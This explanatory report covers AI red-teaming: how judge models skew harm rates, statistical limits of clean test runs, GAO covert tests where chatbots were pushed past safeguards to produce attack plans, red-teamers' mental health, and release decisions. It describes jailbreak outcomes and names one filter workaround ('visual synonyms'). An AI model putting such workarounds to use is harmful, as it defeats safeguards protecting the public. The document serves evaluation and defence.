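People can't read millions of responses, so a red team often has an AI model score them. The scoring model can miss harmful answers, which makes the measured rate of harm too low, or flag harmless ones, which makes it too high.

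Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of harmful responses and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, which sounds respectable. A company uses it on two models, with 1,849 prompts each. The safer model gives 20 harmful responses and the other gives 814:

| | Safer model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 20 (1.1%) | 814 (44%) |
| Correctly flagged | 18 | 733 |
| Wrongly flagged | 37 | 21 |
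| Measured violation rate | 3.0% | 41% |

The judge makes the safer model look almost three times as bad as it is and the other model look slightly better than it is. About two thirds of its flags on the safer model are false alarms, and that share grows as a model gets safer. The models' true rates differ by a factor of about 40, but their measured rates differ by a factor of about 14.

Scale's judge must have raised fewer false alarms than this on the two best models, because they scored under 1 percent. But the low scores don't show how many harmful responses the judge missed. If the judge doesn't recognise disguised attack code, the model that wrote it gets the same score as one that wrote none.

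A judge may also measure something other than what the testers care about. In OpenAI's 2024 study of automated attackers, for example, the moderation tool counted any harmful content as a success, even if it was unrelated to the attacker's assigned goal.

To check a judge, people should read everything it flagged, if there isn't too much, and a random sample of what it passed. They should score the sample without seeing the judge's verdict, for the same reason that Scale's graders score the prompt before the response. In the example above, the judge passed 1,794 of the safer model's responses. If people read a random 300 of these and find nothing harmful, up to about 1 percent of the 1,794, or 18 responses, could still be harmful.

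### What a number of attempts can prove

That 1 percent comes from a calculation that applies to any run of clean results. Suppose testers attack a model 300 times and never succeed. The true chance of success, *p*, may still be above zero. To find the highest value that fits the result reasonably well, we can ask which *p* would produce 300 failures in a row only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

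If 300 attempts produce no harmful output, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of harmful output is about 1 percent. When every attempt is clean, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts. It is about 10 percent after 30 clean attempts, and testers would need about 30,000 to bring it down to 1 in 10,000.

Small chances add up for an attacker who can keep trying. Gray Swan publishes the chance that an attack seeking help with chemical weapons breaks a model's safeguards within one attempt. In November 2026 it gave a figure of 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If every attempt had the same chance, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For Astra and two other new models, this gives:

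| Model | One attempt (measured) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

A single attempt is about four times as likely to break Neon as Astra. Over 100 attempts, the ratio falls to about 1.3, and a patient attacker would probably break either one.

Real attempts aren't independent, however, so assuming they are can overstate or understate the risk. If 14 of 1,000 attack methods always work on a model and the rest never do, a method picked at random has a 1.4 percent chance of success. Attackers facing that model, with the same published score, can have very different chances. Someone who picks one method at random and repeats it 100 times still has a 1.4 percent chance. Someone who tries 100 different methods has about a 77 percent chance, and someone who has read about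 one of the 14 online will succeed on the first try.

The formula also leaves out what attackers learn from refusals and how each message in a conversation builds on the ones before it. It doesn't include how developers close accounts or block a method that has worked, which makes later attempts harder.

Success can be uneven, as it was in Gray Swan's public contest of 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 entrants sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or 2.8 percent of the time. Only 1,179 entrants, about a quarter, succeeded at all, and they averaged 133 breaks each. If every entrant had sent the average of more than 1,200 messages, with a 2.8 percent chance each time, practically all of them would have succeeded.

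Some of the others probably gave up after a few messages, so the totals can't separate skill from persistence. The models also differed greatly, with entrants breaking GPT-6.1 Terra on 0.3 percent of attempts and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL on 11.4 percent. Few pairings of person and model would have had a success rate near 2.8 percent.

Dependence between attempts weakens clean results too. If the 300 failed attempts were really three methods repeated 100 times each, and each method either always works or never does, the testers have learned about only three methods. The same calculation with 3 in place of 300 gives an upper bound of 63 percent. Even 300 different methods only provide evidence about similar methods, and the next attacker may think of something else. A report that gives the number of attempts should therefore also give the number of distinct methods.

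### The covert tests reported in November 2026

On 18 November 2026, news outlets reported that investigators had got leading chatbots to plan terrorist attacks. The original source is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates public matters for Congress. In April, GAO staff randomly assigned each of the four most-used AI platforms (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) to one of two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties or an attack on the electrical grid.

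Each of the four platforms took less than 12 hours to produce plans that GAO judged feasible, with specific targets and methods. The safeguards reacted in every test, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) adds that the investigators ran each test once and consulted the commander of a big-city bomb squad about the results.

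Anyone who wants to weigh these results needs to ask several things, and only some of the answers are public:

| What to ask | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which model gave which answer, and with what settings? | The names of the four platforms, but not which one produced which plan |
| What did the testers type, and how skilled were they? | They used common techniques, and the time needed could vary with the user's experience |
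| How often did they try? | One test per platform |
| Would the plans have worked? | Investigators checked the parts they could check safely, through research, surveillance and interviews |
| How much did the chatbot add? | The information wasn't new, but the platforms assembled it in hours |
| Would anybody have stopped a real attacker? | Platforms refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts |
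| Would it work now? | The companies say they have improved their safeguards since the spring |

The tests are good evidence that a determined person could get this kind of help in spring 2026. One success is enough to show it was possible, and experts checked the answers. The result is more worrying because common techniques were enough.

The four successes are poor evidence of how likely an attacker was to succeed. If the platforms were interchangeable, four successes out of four would put the success rate above about 47 percent with 95 percent confidence, but that bound doesn't hold here because the platforms have different safeguards and faced different scenarios. For the same reason, nobody can use the results to rank the platforms. The investigators never asked the platform that helped plan a grid attack to help with a bomb, for example, and it might have refused.

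The danger to the public depends most on how much the chatbots added. The online summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says the platforms did in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. An uplift study, like the AI Security Institute's on recovering a virus, could test that estimate. An attacker also has to buy materials and build the device without getting caught or hurt, and a written plan leaves most of that work undone.

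GAO had good reason to redact the details, because a full transcript would be a set of instructions for an attack. It shared its findings with the companies when they asked, so the people best placed to fix the safeguards could see more than the public.

### Why rates from different exercises don't compare

A month earlier, CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that three in five models had failed a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. Put beside the other results, this makes a confusing picture:

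| Exercise | Result | What the testers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-misuse prompts | Under 1% for the two best models | Single messages |
| Chemical-misuse benchmark | 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra | Attacks of one or more messages |
| November contest | 2.8% | Messages from contestants |
| Terrorism test | Three in five | Models |
| Covert attack planning | Four out of four | Efforts of up to 12 hours |

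The figures range from under 1 percent to 100 percent, and they could all be true of the same model. A model that refuses 99 out of 100 single messages may still give a bad answer during a 12-hour effort, and so fail a test that allows none.

Converting everything to the same unit wouldn't solve the problem, because the exercises also differed in subject, in how hard the attackers tried and in what counted as a harmful answer. The 2026 study of framing found that even the instructions to the attackers can change a success rate. The prompts in a test set also aren't a random sample of what criminals type, so Scale's 44 percent isn't the chance that a criminal who uses the open-weight model will get help.

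Comparisons within one exercise are much more reliable. Scale put the same prompts to all six models and scored them with the same rule, so its ranking is more informative than any individual percentage. Even then, a model can look better than it is if its developer trained it on similar prompts. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private to prevent this.

### The charge of security theatre

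*Security theatre* means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University applied the phrase to the way companies and policymakers talked about red-teaming. They accept that red-teaming is useful, but say that presenting it as a "panacea for every possible risk" verges on security theatre.

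They reviewed the 104 research papers and six exercises (on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two generations of Claude and the models attacked at DEF CON). They also read the comments that companies, academics and others sent to NIST, the US standards agency, about how to test generative AI.

The six exercises had little in common. Crowdworkers and event participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the expert exercises lasted six or seven months. Testers short of time tended to return to whichever harm was easiest to elicit, so harder ones may have gone untested. Companies had no common standard for what to publish. Examples of the harmful behaviour found were released for only three of the exercises, and the full cost was released for none.

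All six exercises found problems, but none led the developer to withhold the model, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed what the testers found. Feffer and colleagues worry that red-teaming could become a way to rubber-stamp products. Internal teams may be reluctant to recommend blocking a release, and external teams usually can't block one.

This is strong evidence that the public couldn't judge the exercises, but weaker evidence that the exercises did no good. Six cases chosen from public reports can't represent the whole industry, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that companies may do more in private. None of the six led to a cancelled release, but that proves little by itself, since a company that fixes a serious flaw before launch has no need to cancel.

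The same review contains the best defence of red-teaming, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. A red team can do this with a biased sample of attacks, a few unusual testers and no meaningful success rate, because one reproducible failure is useful however the tester found it. Certifying a model as safe would require evidence about attacks nobody tried, which results from other attacks cannot supply, however many there are.

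Red-teaming can fairly be called theatre when a company says only that it red-teamed its model and offers this as proof of safety, but not when the company reports what its testers looked for, what they found and what they left out. Developers' reports have improved since 2024. OpenAI, for example, has described universal jailbreaks it found while testing GPT-5.6's safeguards, and has warned readers that one of its test sets makes GPT-6 Astra look better than it is.

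Governments can also leave the public uninformed. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems, including one of Meta's Llama models, at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. NIST ran the exercise with the organisation Humane Intelligence, and the teams found 139 new ways round the systems' safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the results went unpublished, reportedly for political reasons. As a result, other developers with similar safeguards had no report to learn from.

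## Protecting the mental health of red-teamers

A red-teamer testing a model for racist output might spend a day reading white supremacist forums, writing prompts in the same voice, and deciding which of the model's replies are hateful enough to report. Content moderators also see hateful material all day, but strangers wrote it, whereas red-teamers have to think of it themselves, get the model to produce it, and count it as a success when it does.

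*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes red-teaming as *interactional labour*. The red-teamer plays a malicious person, imagines the harm that person could do, documents what the model produced and then starts again. The paper argues that this work can cause *moral injury*, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest values. A red-teamer can look at a violent picture without much distress and still feel ashamed of having known how to make the model produce it. Some red-teamers worry that being good at the job shows they have a sinister imagination.

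### What red-teamers report

The direct evidence comes from small studies. In the summer of 2023, Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22 (*AURA*, 2024). Many did more than one of these jobs. Nine of those surveyed and seven of those interviewed did red-teaming.

One interviewee had to "dive into white supremacist blogs", learn how people talked there and bring that language back to the team. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for making it produce harmful output. Content workers also described intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and constant alertness to danger, but most of them were moderators or labellers rather than red-teamers.

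The survey results were milder than one might expect from the interviews. On average, people rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. Those who worked with content for longer at a stretch tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.43), and the length of these stretches accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in sleep quality. Red-teamers typically spent 15 hours a week on such content, while most people in the survey spent 30 to 40.

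In workshops, Zhang and colleagues later asked 14 content workers whether a list of problems matched their experience. Moral injury was among the problems they agreed with least. Only one of the workers tested AI systems, as a volunteer, so this is better evidence about moderators and labellers than about red-teamers.

The Chinese red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* said the work badly affected their mental health. Working with images and video was especially hard, particularly when they had to label graphic or pornographic material. Most of their companies offered no formal support. "We have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health," one said. Another felt guilty about adding to colleagues' distress.

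One of the two women in the study said her company had changed who tested for AI-generated pornography. When she joined, most of the testers were men. Her manager said the work could affect men's health, and a male colleague who had left told her it had harmed his sex life. Managers gradually gave the work to women, whom they considered more stable and less likely to quit. This account comes mainly from one person, so we can't tell from it how common the practice is. But if she is right, the company recognised that the work was harmful and responded by moving it from men to women.

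In Anthropic's 2022 exercise, by contrast, the company measured crowdworkers' well-being and found that they generally enjoyed the task. The workers chose their own topics and could stop taking tasks if they disliked the work, so the people who did most of it were probably those who minded it least. The result suggests that red-teaming need not be distressing, at least for people who choose it and control what they see.

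### Evidence from other work

Pendse and colleagues collected no new data. They argue mainly from people whose activities resemble some part of red-teaming:

| Group | What researchers found | Difference from red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Veterans who had killed had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, even after allowing for the violence they had seen | They harmed real people |
| Slaughterhouse workers | More depression and anxiety, along with intrusive thoughts | They killed real animals |
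| People giving electric shocks to a virtual learner | Physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real | The experiment was brief and tested immediate reactions |
| Actors | Some developed symptoms of the patients they played, or confused a character's thoughts with their own | They perform with their whole bodies, and often play one role for a long time |
| Content moderators | Those who saw distressing material more often had more distress | They mostly watch and don't play the offender |

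The experiment with the virtual learner is probably the closest comparison, because it tested whether harming someone they knew was artificial would upset people. It did, and they still showed some stress when the learner communicated only by text. But a racing heart during an experiment is very different from lasting guilt. These comparisons are a good reason to take precautions, but an employer can't use them to predict how many red-teamers will become ill.

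### Forty-five minutes of insults about oneself

The most detailed measurements come from a South Korean study, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026). Its participants were 20 students and graduates of *jibangdae*, a derogatory name for universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans look down on people who attended these universities, which can affect their chances of finding a job or a spouse.

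The researchers advertised on two online forums, and 117 people expressed interest. Applicants described how the stereotype had hurt them and completed a questionnaire about trauma. Seven had symptoms that suggested the study might harm them, so the researchers excluded them and gave them information about counselling.

Each participant had 20 minutes of training and then spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot produce stereotypes about people like themselves. They could use prompt templates, but many drew on their own lives. A private tutor, for instance, had heard that parents in wealthy areas wanted tutors from prestigious universities, so he had the chatbot play a parent gossiping about a tutor from a less prestigious one. Participants made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 16 unsuccessful and 14 ambiguous.

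They completed psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the task:

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem (how they saw their group and their place in it) | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No clear change | About 0.3 |
| Positive feelings | No clear change | About 0.1 |

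The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the participants' changes. The last two figures follow from the study's published test statistics. If the changes followed a bell curve, an effect of 1.08 would mean about 86 percent of such people felt more distressed afterwards. Because the study had only 20 participants, the true effect could plausibly be between about 0.5 and 1.6.

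The increases in distress and negative feelings are unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in collective self-esteem is less certain, because a change that large would occur by chance about one time in 20, and testing six main measures made at least one such result more likely. Individual self-esteem also fell slightly, but a study this small could easily miss a modest effect.

Five participants had reactions that worried the researchers, who recommended follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults without arguing. Others felt that their future might go badly, felt that their group had overshadowed them as individuals, or felt drained and ashamed. One participant said, "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me". She found the insults hard to dismiss because she thought the model had learned what people privately believed.

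Failed attacks could also distress participants. Some felt relieved when the chatbot refused to insult them, and a few found its replies moving. But one man repeatedly used his own experiences to try to get the chatbot to call him inferior. He failed every time and felt ashamed of having tried.

Most participants were nevertheless positive about the session and willing to take part again. They were proud of their successful attacks and thought they were helping to protect others who, like them, came from regional universities. A participant could still feel hurt as well as useful. One woman said, "I succeeded in the attack too well that it actually made me angry." Participants also said they trusted AI less readily than before. Fourteen wanted more than 45 minutes, four thought the time was about right, and one stopped ten minutes early.

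The study had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking a chatbot from the effect of reading insults. Participants rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10, and any task that demanding might have raised their distress. Answering questions about stigma beforehand may also have made them more sensitive to it.

The results also don't apply directly to other red-teamers. The screening removed the people most likely to suffer, so a company that skipped it might see worse reactions. But the participants' task involved a stereotype that had already hurt many of them, and testers looking for bad tax advice would find the work much less distressing.

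The participants filled in the second questionnaire before they had rested, and the researchers didn't measure their feelings again. They offered free counselling contacts for a week, and nobody reported lasting distress. This is reassuring about a single session, but it doesn't show whether people can do the same work every week without harm.

### Telling people what they will see

The first protection is an honest description of the work, given early enough for people to refuse it, but crowdworkers often don't get one. For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design crowdsourced tasks involving sensitive material, nine of whom had asked workers to write adversarial prompts. Most of these designers had to decide for themselves what to disclose, so they guessed how much workers could tolerate. One assumed that regular internet users had already seen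 similar material. Another reviewed the material with colleagues and agreed on a limit without asking any workers.

The researchers' warnings ranged from a clear statement that a task contained hate speech to a list of keywords such as "toxicity". Some kept their warnings vague because they feared that specific ones would scare workers away or influence their answers. The concern about influencing answers is reasonable if a researcher wants to know whether people notice bias without prompting, but it makes little sense for red-teaming, where the instructions have to name the harm anyway.

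Few designers faced any penalty for leaving out a warning. One said that his company had a policy but there would be "no consequences" for ignoring it. Ethics boards had exempted the academic designers' projects from the stricter rules on research with people.

Designers could also fail to notice when a task harmed workers. On one platform, only workers who finished a task got a feedback form, so those who left because they were upset had no chance to say so. One designer stopped asking for feedback because he thought workers would exaggerate. Another asked and learned that a worker believed the task had given him post-traumatic stress disorder.

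*Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) reports suggestions from 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform employees for improving content warnings. The workers wanted to know what a task contained and how severe the content was. The designers disagreed about what "sensitive" meant. One thought it referred to private information, while another thought of Netflix's warnings about nudity and violence. A platform employee proposed giving probabilities, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a particular kind of material.

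The case for specific warnings rests mainly on workers' opinions and the need for consent. Warnings may not make the material easier to bear. Qian and colleagues cite research on social media in which some warnings made people more anxious before they saw the material, especially if they had experienced trauma. But people can't consent to work that nobody has described to them, so a company should give the warning even if it causes some anxiety.

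Education may help more with the distress itself. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who already know about bias in technology are less affected by it. They recommend teaching testers that a chatbot's confident answers may have no factual basis. Knowing this might have helped the participants who took insults as society's judgment, though the study didn't test it.

Suppose a company wants people to test whether its voice assistant encourages self-harm. It could tell them:

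"You will play a person in distress who asks our assistant about self-harm. In trial runs, about one reply in ten encouraged it, and a few described methods. Each session lasts 45 minutes, and you can do at most two a week. You may change topic, skip a conversation or stop, and we will still pay you for the full session. You may tell anyone how the work affects you, and you may discuss its content with a doctor or therapist."

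### Choice, pay and limits

Another protection is to let testers choose their topics, though the support for this is also mostly opinion. Some crowdworkers wanted filters to hide particular subjects, while others feared losing work and preferred to decide task by task. Designers worried that too few testers would remain. Testers also need to know their own limits to choose well, and one worker realized he never wanted to see people getting injured only after a task showed him a violent fight.

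Letting testers choose their work can also conflict with good testing, because the people best able to recognise an insult are often those it hurts most. A red-teamer in *AURA* wanted a diverse team for this reason but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about oneself "can have a long-term effect on you". A company shouldn't assume that its only Muslim tester will handle every prompt about Islam. It should ask each person privately, make refusal easy, and check from time to time who is doing the most distressing work. Such checks might have helped the Chinese company that moved pornography testing to women notice a pattern.

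How testers are paid affects whether they feel free to stop. If a company pays by the number of harmful responses, a tester who is upset has a reason to keep going. Contests that reward only successful jailbreaks create the same pressure. Paying by the hour reduces it only if the company also limits hours, because testers can still earn more by working longer. In *AURA*, content workers felt pressure to work long hours whether their managers counted time or volume.

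Crowdworkers who leave a task early often lose all their pay for it. One task designer promised workers that quitting wouldn't count against them, but didn't pay those who quit. A worker told Qian and colleagues that part of a task had stressed her badly, but she "had no option than to complete it". Several workers asked for partial pay in such cases, and some designers agreed. Kim and colleagues promised full pay to anyone who stopped. This seems sensible, although they didn't test whether it reduced harm.

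Workers also wanted higher rates for upsetting tasks. One earned $12.50 an hour, and several thought $30 to $50 would be fairer. Some designers feared that higher pay would tempt people into work they couldn't handle. That is a real danger, but low pay doesn't protect people who need the money. Paying workers in full even if they stop early removes the pressure to finish, though some might still start a task they would otherwise avoid.

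Limits on exposure have somewhat better support, because the *AURA* survey linked longer hours to worse sleep. The survey doesn't prove that longer hours caused the worse sleep, and most of the people surveyed weren't red-teamers. Pendse and colleagues also draw on journalism, where trainers compare disturbing images to radiation and advise people to track their exposure. A journalist might write down personal warning signs, such as drinking more or missing deadlines, and cut back when they appear. Researchers who study social workers recommend giving each person a variety of cases, which a red team could copy by alternating between topics such as hate speech and fraud.

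Testers can't always judge when they should stop. Most of the Korean participants wanted to continue, even though their distress had risen on average. Fixing the length of a session beforehand is therefore safer than relying on people to stop when they feel bad.

Short sessions can make testing less thorough, since some jailbreaks take hours. The team can save the conversation and let a colleague continue the next day. Rotation reduces each person's exposure, but more people see the material. For the most upsetting subjects, a few willing testers with strict limits may be better than a rota that includes everyone.

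### Leaving the role and getting help

Actors use a practice called *de-roling* to separate themselves from a character after a performance, for example by thinking of the character as another person. Pendse and colleagues suggest that red-teamers could do the same with the malicious users they imitate, and use a separate computer profile or chat program for the work. A tester could close the "scammer" account at the end of a session and write the report under her own name. This takes little effort, but the support for it comes from acting rather than red-teaming.

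Kim and colleagues propose counting safe replies as successes too. Participants in their study succeeded only when the chatbot insulted them, which partly explains why their successes felt so bad. Recording good refusals would give testers something else to look for and show developers which refusals people found convincing. Participants had complained that the safe answers all sounded the same.

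Pendse and colleagues also recommend describing red-teaming as playful, creative or a way of bearing witness to harm. This may help people who doubt the value of their work, but an employer could easily use it to avoid changing the work. Telling testers which faults the company fixed because of their findings would be more convincing. Content workers in *AURA* wanted this kind of feedback and rarely got it.

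Talking to colleagues may help red-teamers, since research on moderators found that it was associated with lower distress. Actors use group discussions after difficult roles, and one red-teamer in *AURA* found group therapy helpful because others were having similar experiences. These findings don't show that talking reduces distress, since people who feel better may talk more.

A debriefing should focus on how the work felt. If everyone describes the worst thing they saw, the meeting exposes the whole team to all of it. One content worker compared seeking comfort from family to giving them "second-hand smoke".

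Clinical care is the only protection here with clear support from trials, in which some psychological therapies helped adults with post-traumatic stress disorder. The participants were already ill, so the trials don't show that occasional counselling keeps red-teamers well. In one study of moderators, using mental health services wasn't associated with lower distress, perhaps because the most distressed people were most likely to seek help.

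Red-teamers may also not use the support they are offered. Everyone in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support, but only five of the nine red-teamers had used it. One didn't feel affected enough. Another said that well-being sessions were "not for vendors", meaning contract staff. Moderators in other studies had avoided counsellors because they were afraid of upsetting the counsellors or thought the counsellors might report to the employer. A company should therefore pay for independent counsellors who know what the job involves, and let contractors see them both during their contracts and for some time afterwards.

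In the Korean study, staff trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress, and each participant had a break with an optional breathing exercise before the interview. The researchers combined these precautions with the screening and didn't compare them, so nobody can tell which helped. A trial could assign some testers to a debriefing and others to an ordinary break, and measure distress in both groups a few weeks later.

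Confidentiality rules can undermine all of this. A tester who has promised not to reveal anything about a model may think she can't tell her therapist why she isn't sleeping. Pendse and colleagues point out that such agreements may not cover feelings, and suggest that red-teamers from different companies meet to discuss how they feel. They also propose a professional association, modelled on actors' unions, that could negotiate health insurance for contractors and time for debriefing. These proposals are opinion, but an employer doesn't need evidence from a trial to add a contract clause allowing testers to speak freely to a doctor, therapist or lawyer.

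### Whether automation spares people

AI attackers can take over the task of inventing harmful requests, which seems to be the part of the job most likely to cause moral injury. Even a list of prepared prompts can help. A red-teamer in *AURA* who used one found it reassuring to think, "I didn't come up with this."

People still have to read the results of automated attacks. Suppose ten testers each attempt four attacks in a session, roughly the Korean rate. Together they write and read 40 conversations. An AI attacker could run 10,000 overnight. If an AI judge flags 2 percent as harmful, reviewers have 200 to confirm, and they may also read 300 of the others to check for harm the judge missed. The reviewers don't have to play the offender, but they read more than twelve times as many conversations as the testers did, including 200 flagged as harmful, so their job looks much more like content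 moderation.

Training the judge can also expose people to harmful material, because developers need correctly labelled examples of it. One Chinese interviewee described the labelling as repetitive and mentally exhausting. He called it a chicken-and-egg problem, since people have to look at the material before a tool can spare others from seeing it. Another said that companies give much of this work to large outside teams, whose members may have less support than the red-teamers they protect.

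A company can keep some of the benefit by limiting what reviewers see. Software can group near-identical conversations so that a person reads only one from each group, and reviewers can stop as soon as they have confirmed a failure. For images, Kim and colleagues cite moderation research in which greyscale made the work less burdensome without impairing people's judgment, but heavy blurring made risks harder to assess.

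Pendse and colleagues expect that as machines take over routine attacks, people will get the material that machines handle badly, which may be stranger and more disturbing. Some of it will also be personal, since companies will still need people like the Korean participants to catch stereotypes that AI judges miss. A company that automates most of its red-teaming may need fewer of these testers, but those who remain could spend a larger share of their time on insults about themselves.

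## Using the findings to decide on a release

Once a red team has listed its findings, the company has to decide what to do about each one and whether to release the model.

### From a finding to a fix

The "visual synonyms" that got testers past DALL-E's block on sexually explicit pictures also work for other forbidden subjects. For instance, someone who wants a gory picture can ask for a pool of red liquid instead of blood.

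A company that receives such a finding starts with *triage*, in which somebody repeats the attack to confirm it, judges how serious it is and assigns it to someone who can fix it. A trick that works with almost any harmless word matters more than one lucky prompt, so testers should try a few dozen variations at this stage, which also helps to locate the cause. If the attack works whenever the request avoids certain words, the safeguard is probably checking only the request's text, not the picture.

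Engineers can then change the model or the product around it. They could ban the words the testers used in an afternoon, but users would soon find others. A filter that examines the finished picture would catch more, however the user worded the request. Retraining the model takes longer and may alter behaviour that was fine before. If no fix is ready in time, the company can launch without the feature.

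After the engineers try to fix a weakness, the red team should attack again, using the original prompts and some new ones that the engineers haven't seen. Without the new prompts, nobody can tell whether the engineers have fixed the weakness or only blocked the examples. Testers should also try harmless requests, because a filter may block those that resemble harmful ones. Suppose a new filter cuts successful attacks from 180 in 200 to 4 in 200, but raises the share of harmless requests that are blocked from 1 to 3 percent. If people make a million harmless requests a day, the company will block 20,000 more of them each day.

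The company then keeps the prompts that worked as a permanent test and reruns them on every new version, in case later training undoes the fix. When OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra, neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on known attacks led to a working exploit. But OpenAI also searched for new methods, found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and added protections against them. One measured part of this search used computing equal to about 200,000 hours (23 years) on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip.

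Some risk always remains, and somebody with the authority to delay the release has to decide whether to accept it. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on. The model refused 82.9 percent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3 percent of the harmless ones, down from 99 percent. OpenAI released the model even though it still gave some kind of answer to about one in six of the harmful requests.

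OpenAI reasons that a novice trying to build a biological weapon would need tailored help repeatedly, so one answer that gets past one layer of protection is a limited danger. This is plausible if the threat model is right. The same argument would be poor for a chatbot that encourages suicide, because a single answer can do the harm.

### What the developers' policies require

The big developers' safety policies set out which abilities call for stronger protection and who may approve a release. The table gives one threshold from each policy. Google DeepMind's column is based on the September 2025 version of its policy.

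| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Preparedness Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, with a Frontier Compliance Framework for legal duties | Frontier Safety Framework |
| Example of a threshold | *Critical* in cybersecurity: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help | *CB-2*: can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | *Cyber uplift*: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
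| What follows | Safeguards before release at the High level, and during development too at the Critical level | An assessment of the risk, and safeguards to match it | A *safety case*, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Who decides | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's own governance bodies |

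Developers use red-team evidence at two points in these decisions. Testers first try to bring out a model's full abilities to help determine whether it has reached a threshold. If it has, they attack the safeguards. OpenAI puts those results in an internal Safeguards Report, which goes to the advisory group and then to the leadership. Anthropic gives outside testers versions of a model with and without its training to avoid harm, and uses their results in its risk ratings and launch decisions. Google DeepMind uses the results of attacks on the safeguards as part of the evidence for the safety case.

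None of the policies sets a pass mark for red-teaming. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It expects any model of this type to have some universal jailbreaks, so it aims to make them slow and difficult to find. People who work for the company that wants to sell the model must judge how slow is enough.

Companies can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic had promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that the company withdrew this promise in February 2026. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections. The argument has some force, but any company can use it at any time because there will always be a competitor.

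### Release decisions in 2026

Developers delayed or restricted several models in 2026, but rarely because of attacks on safeguards. Tests of the models' abilities and behaviour usually came first, and red-teaming then influenced when and in what form developers released the models.

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of the model's skill at hacking. According to ITPro, the partners included Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release. A red team could therefore have done little at that point except confirm that they were inadequate.

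Red-teaming mattered much more when Anthropic prepared a public version. The company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards. According to Anthropic, the US government, AISI, private firms and internal teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking those safeguards in the weeks before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak. On 9 June, less than three months after restricting Mythos, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

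Anthropic was able to launch when it did partly because it started with a very broad filter on biology, which blocked more than it needed to, and refined it afterwards. Waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The choice was reasonable because the company can later loosen a filter that annoys biologists, but it can't take back dangerous advice.

OpenAI's decision to slow GPT-6 Astra in August also began with tests of ability. Internal evaluations and expert assessments led the company to warn on 7 August that the model might be at the Critical level. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

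The later expert assessments show how such a test differs from an attack on safeguards. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in. They supervised for safety but could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a build that lacked some of the normal protections, and it adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke into a hardened operating system within 12 hours. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was at the Critical level.

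Red-teaming then helped OpenAI judge whether it could release such a model safely. The company ran its own automated attacks and hired four private red-teaming firms. It showed the firms which layer of protection had blocked each request, information that ordinary users can't see. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning, and limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

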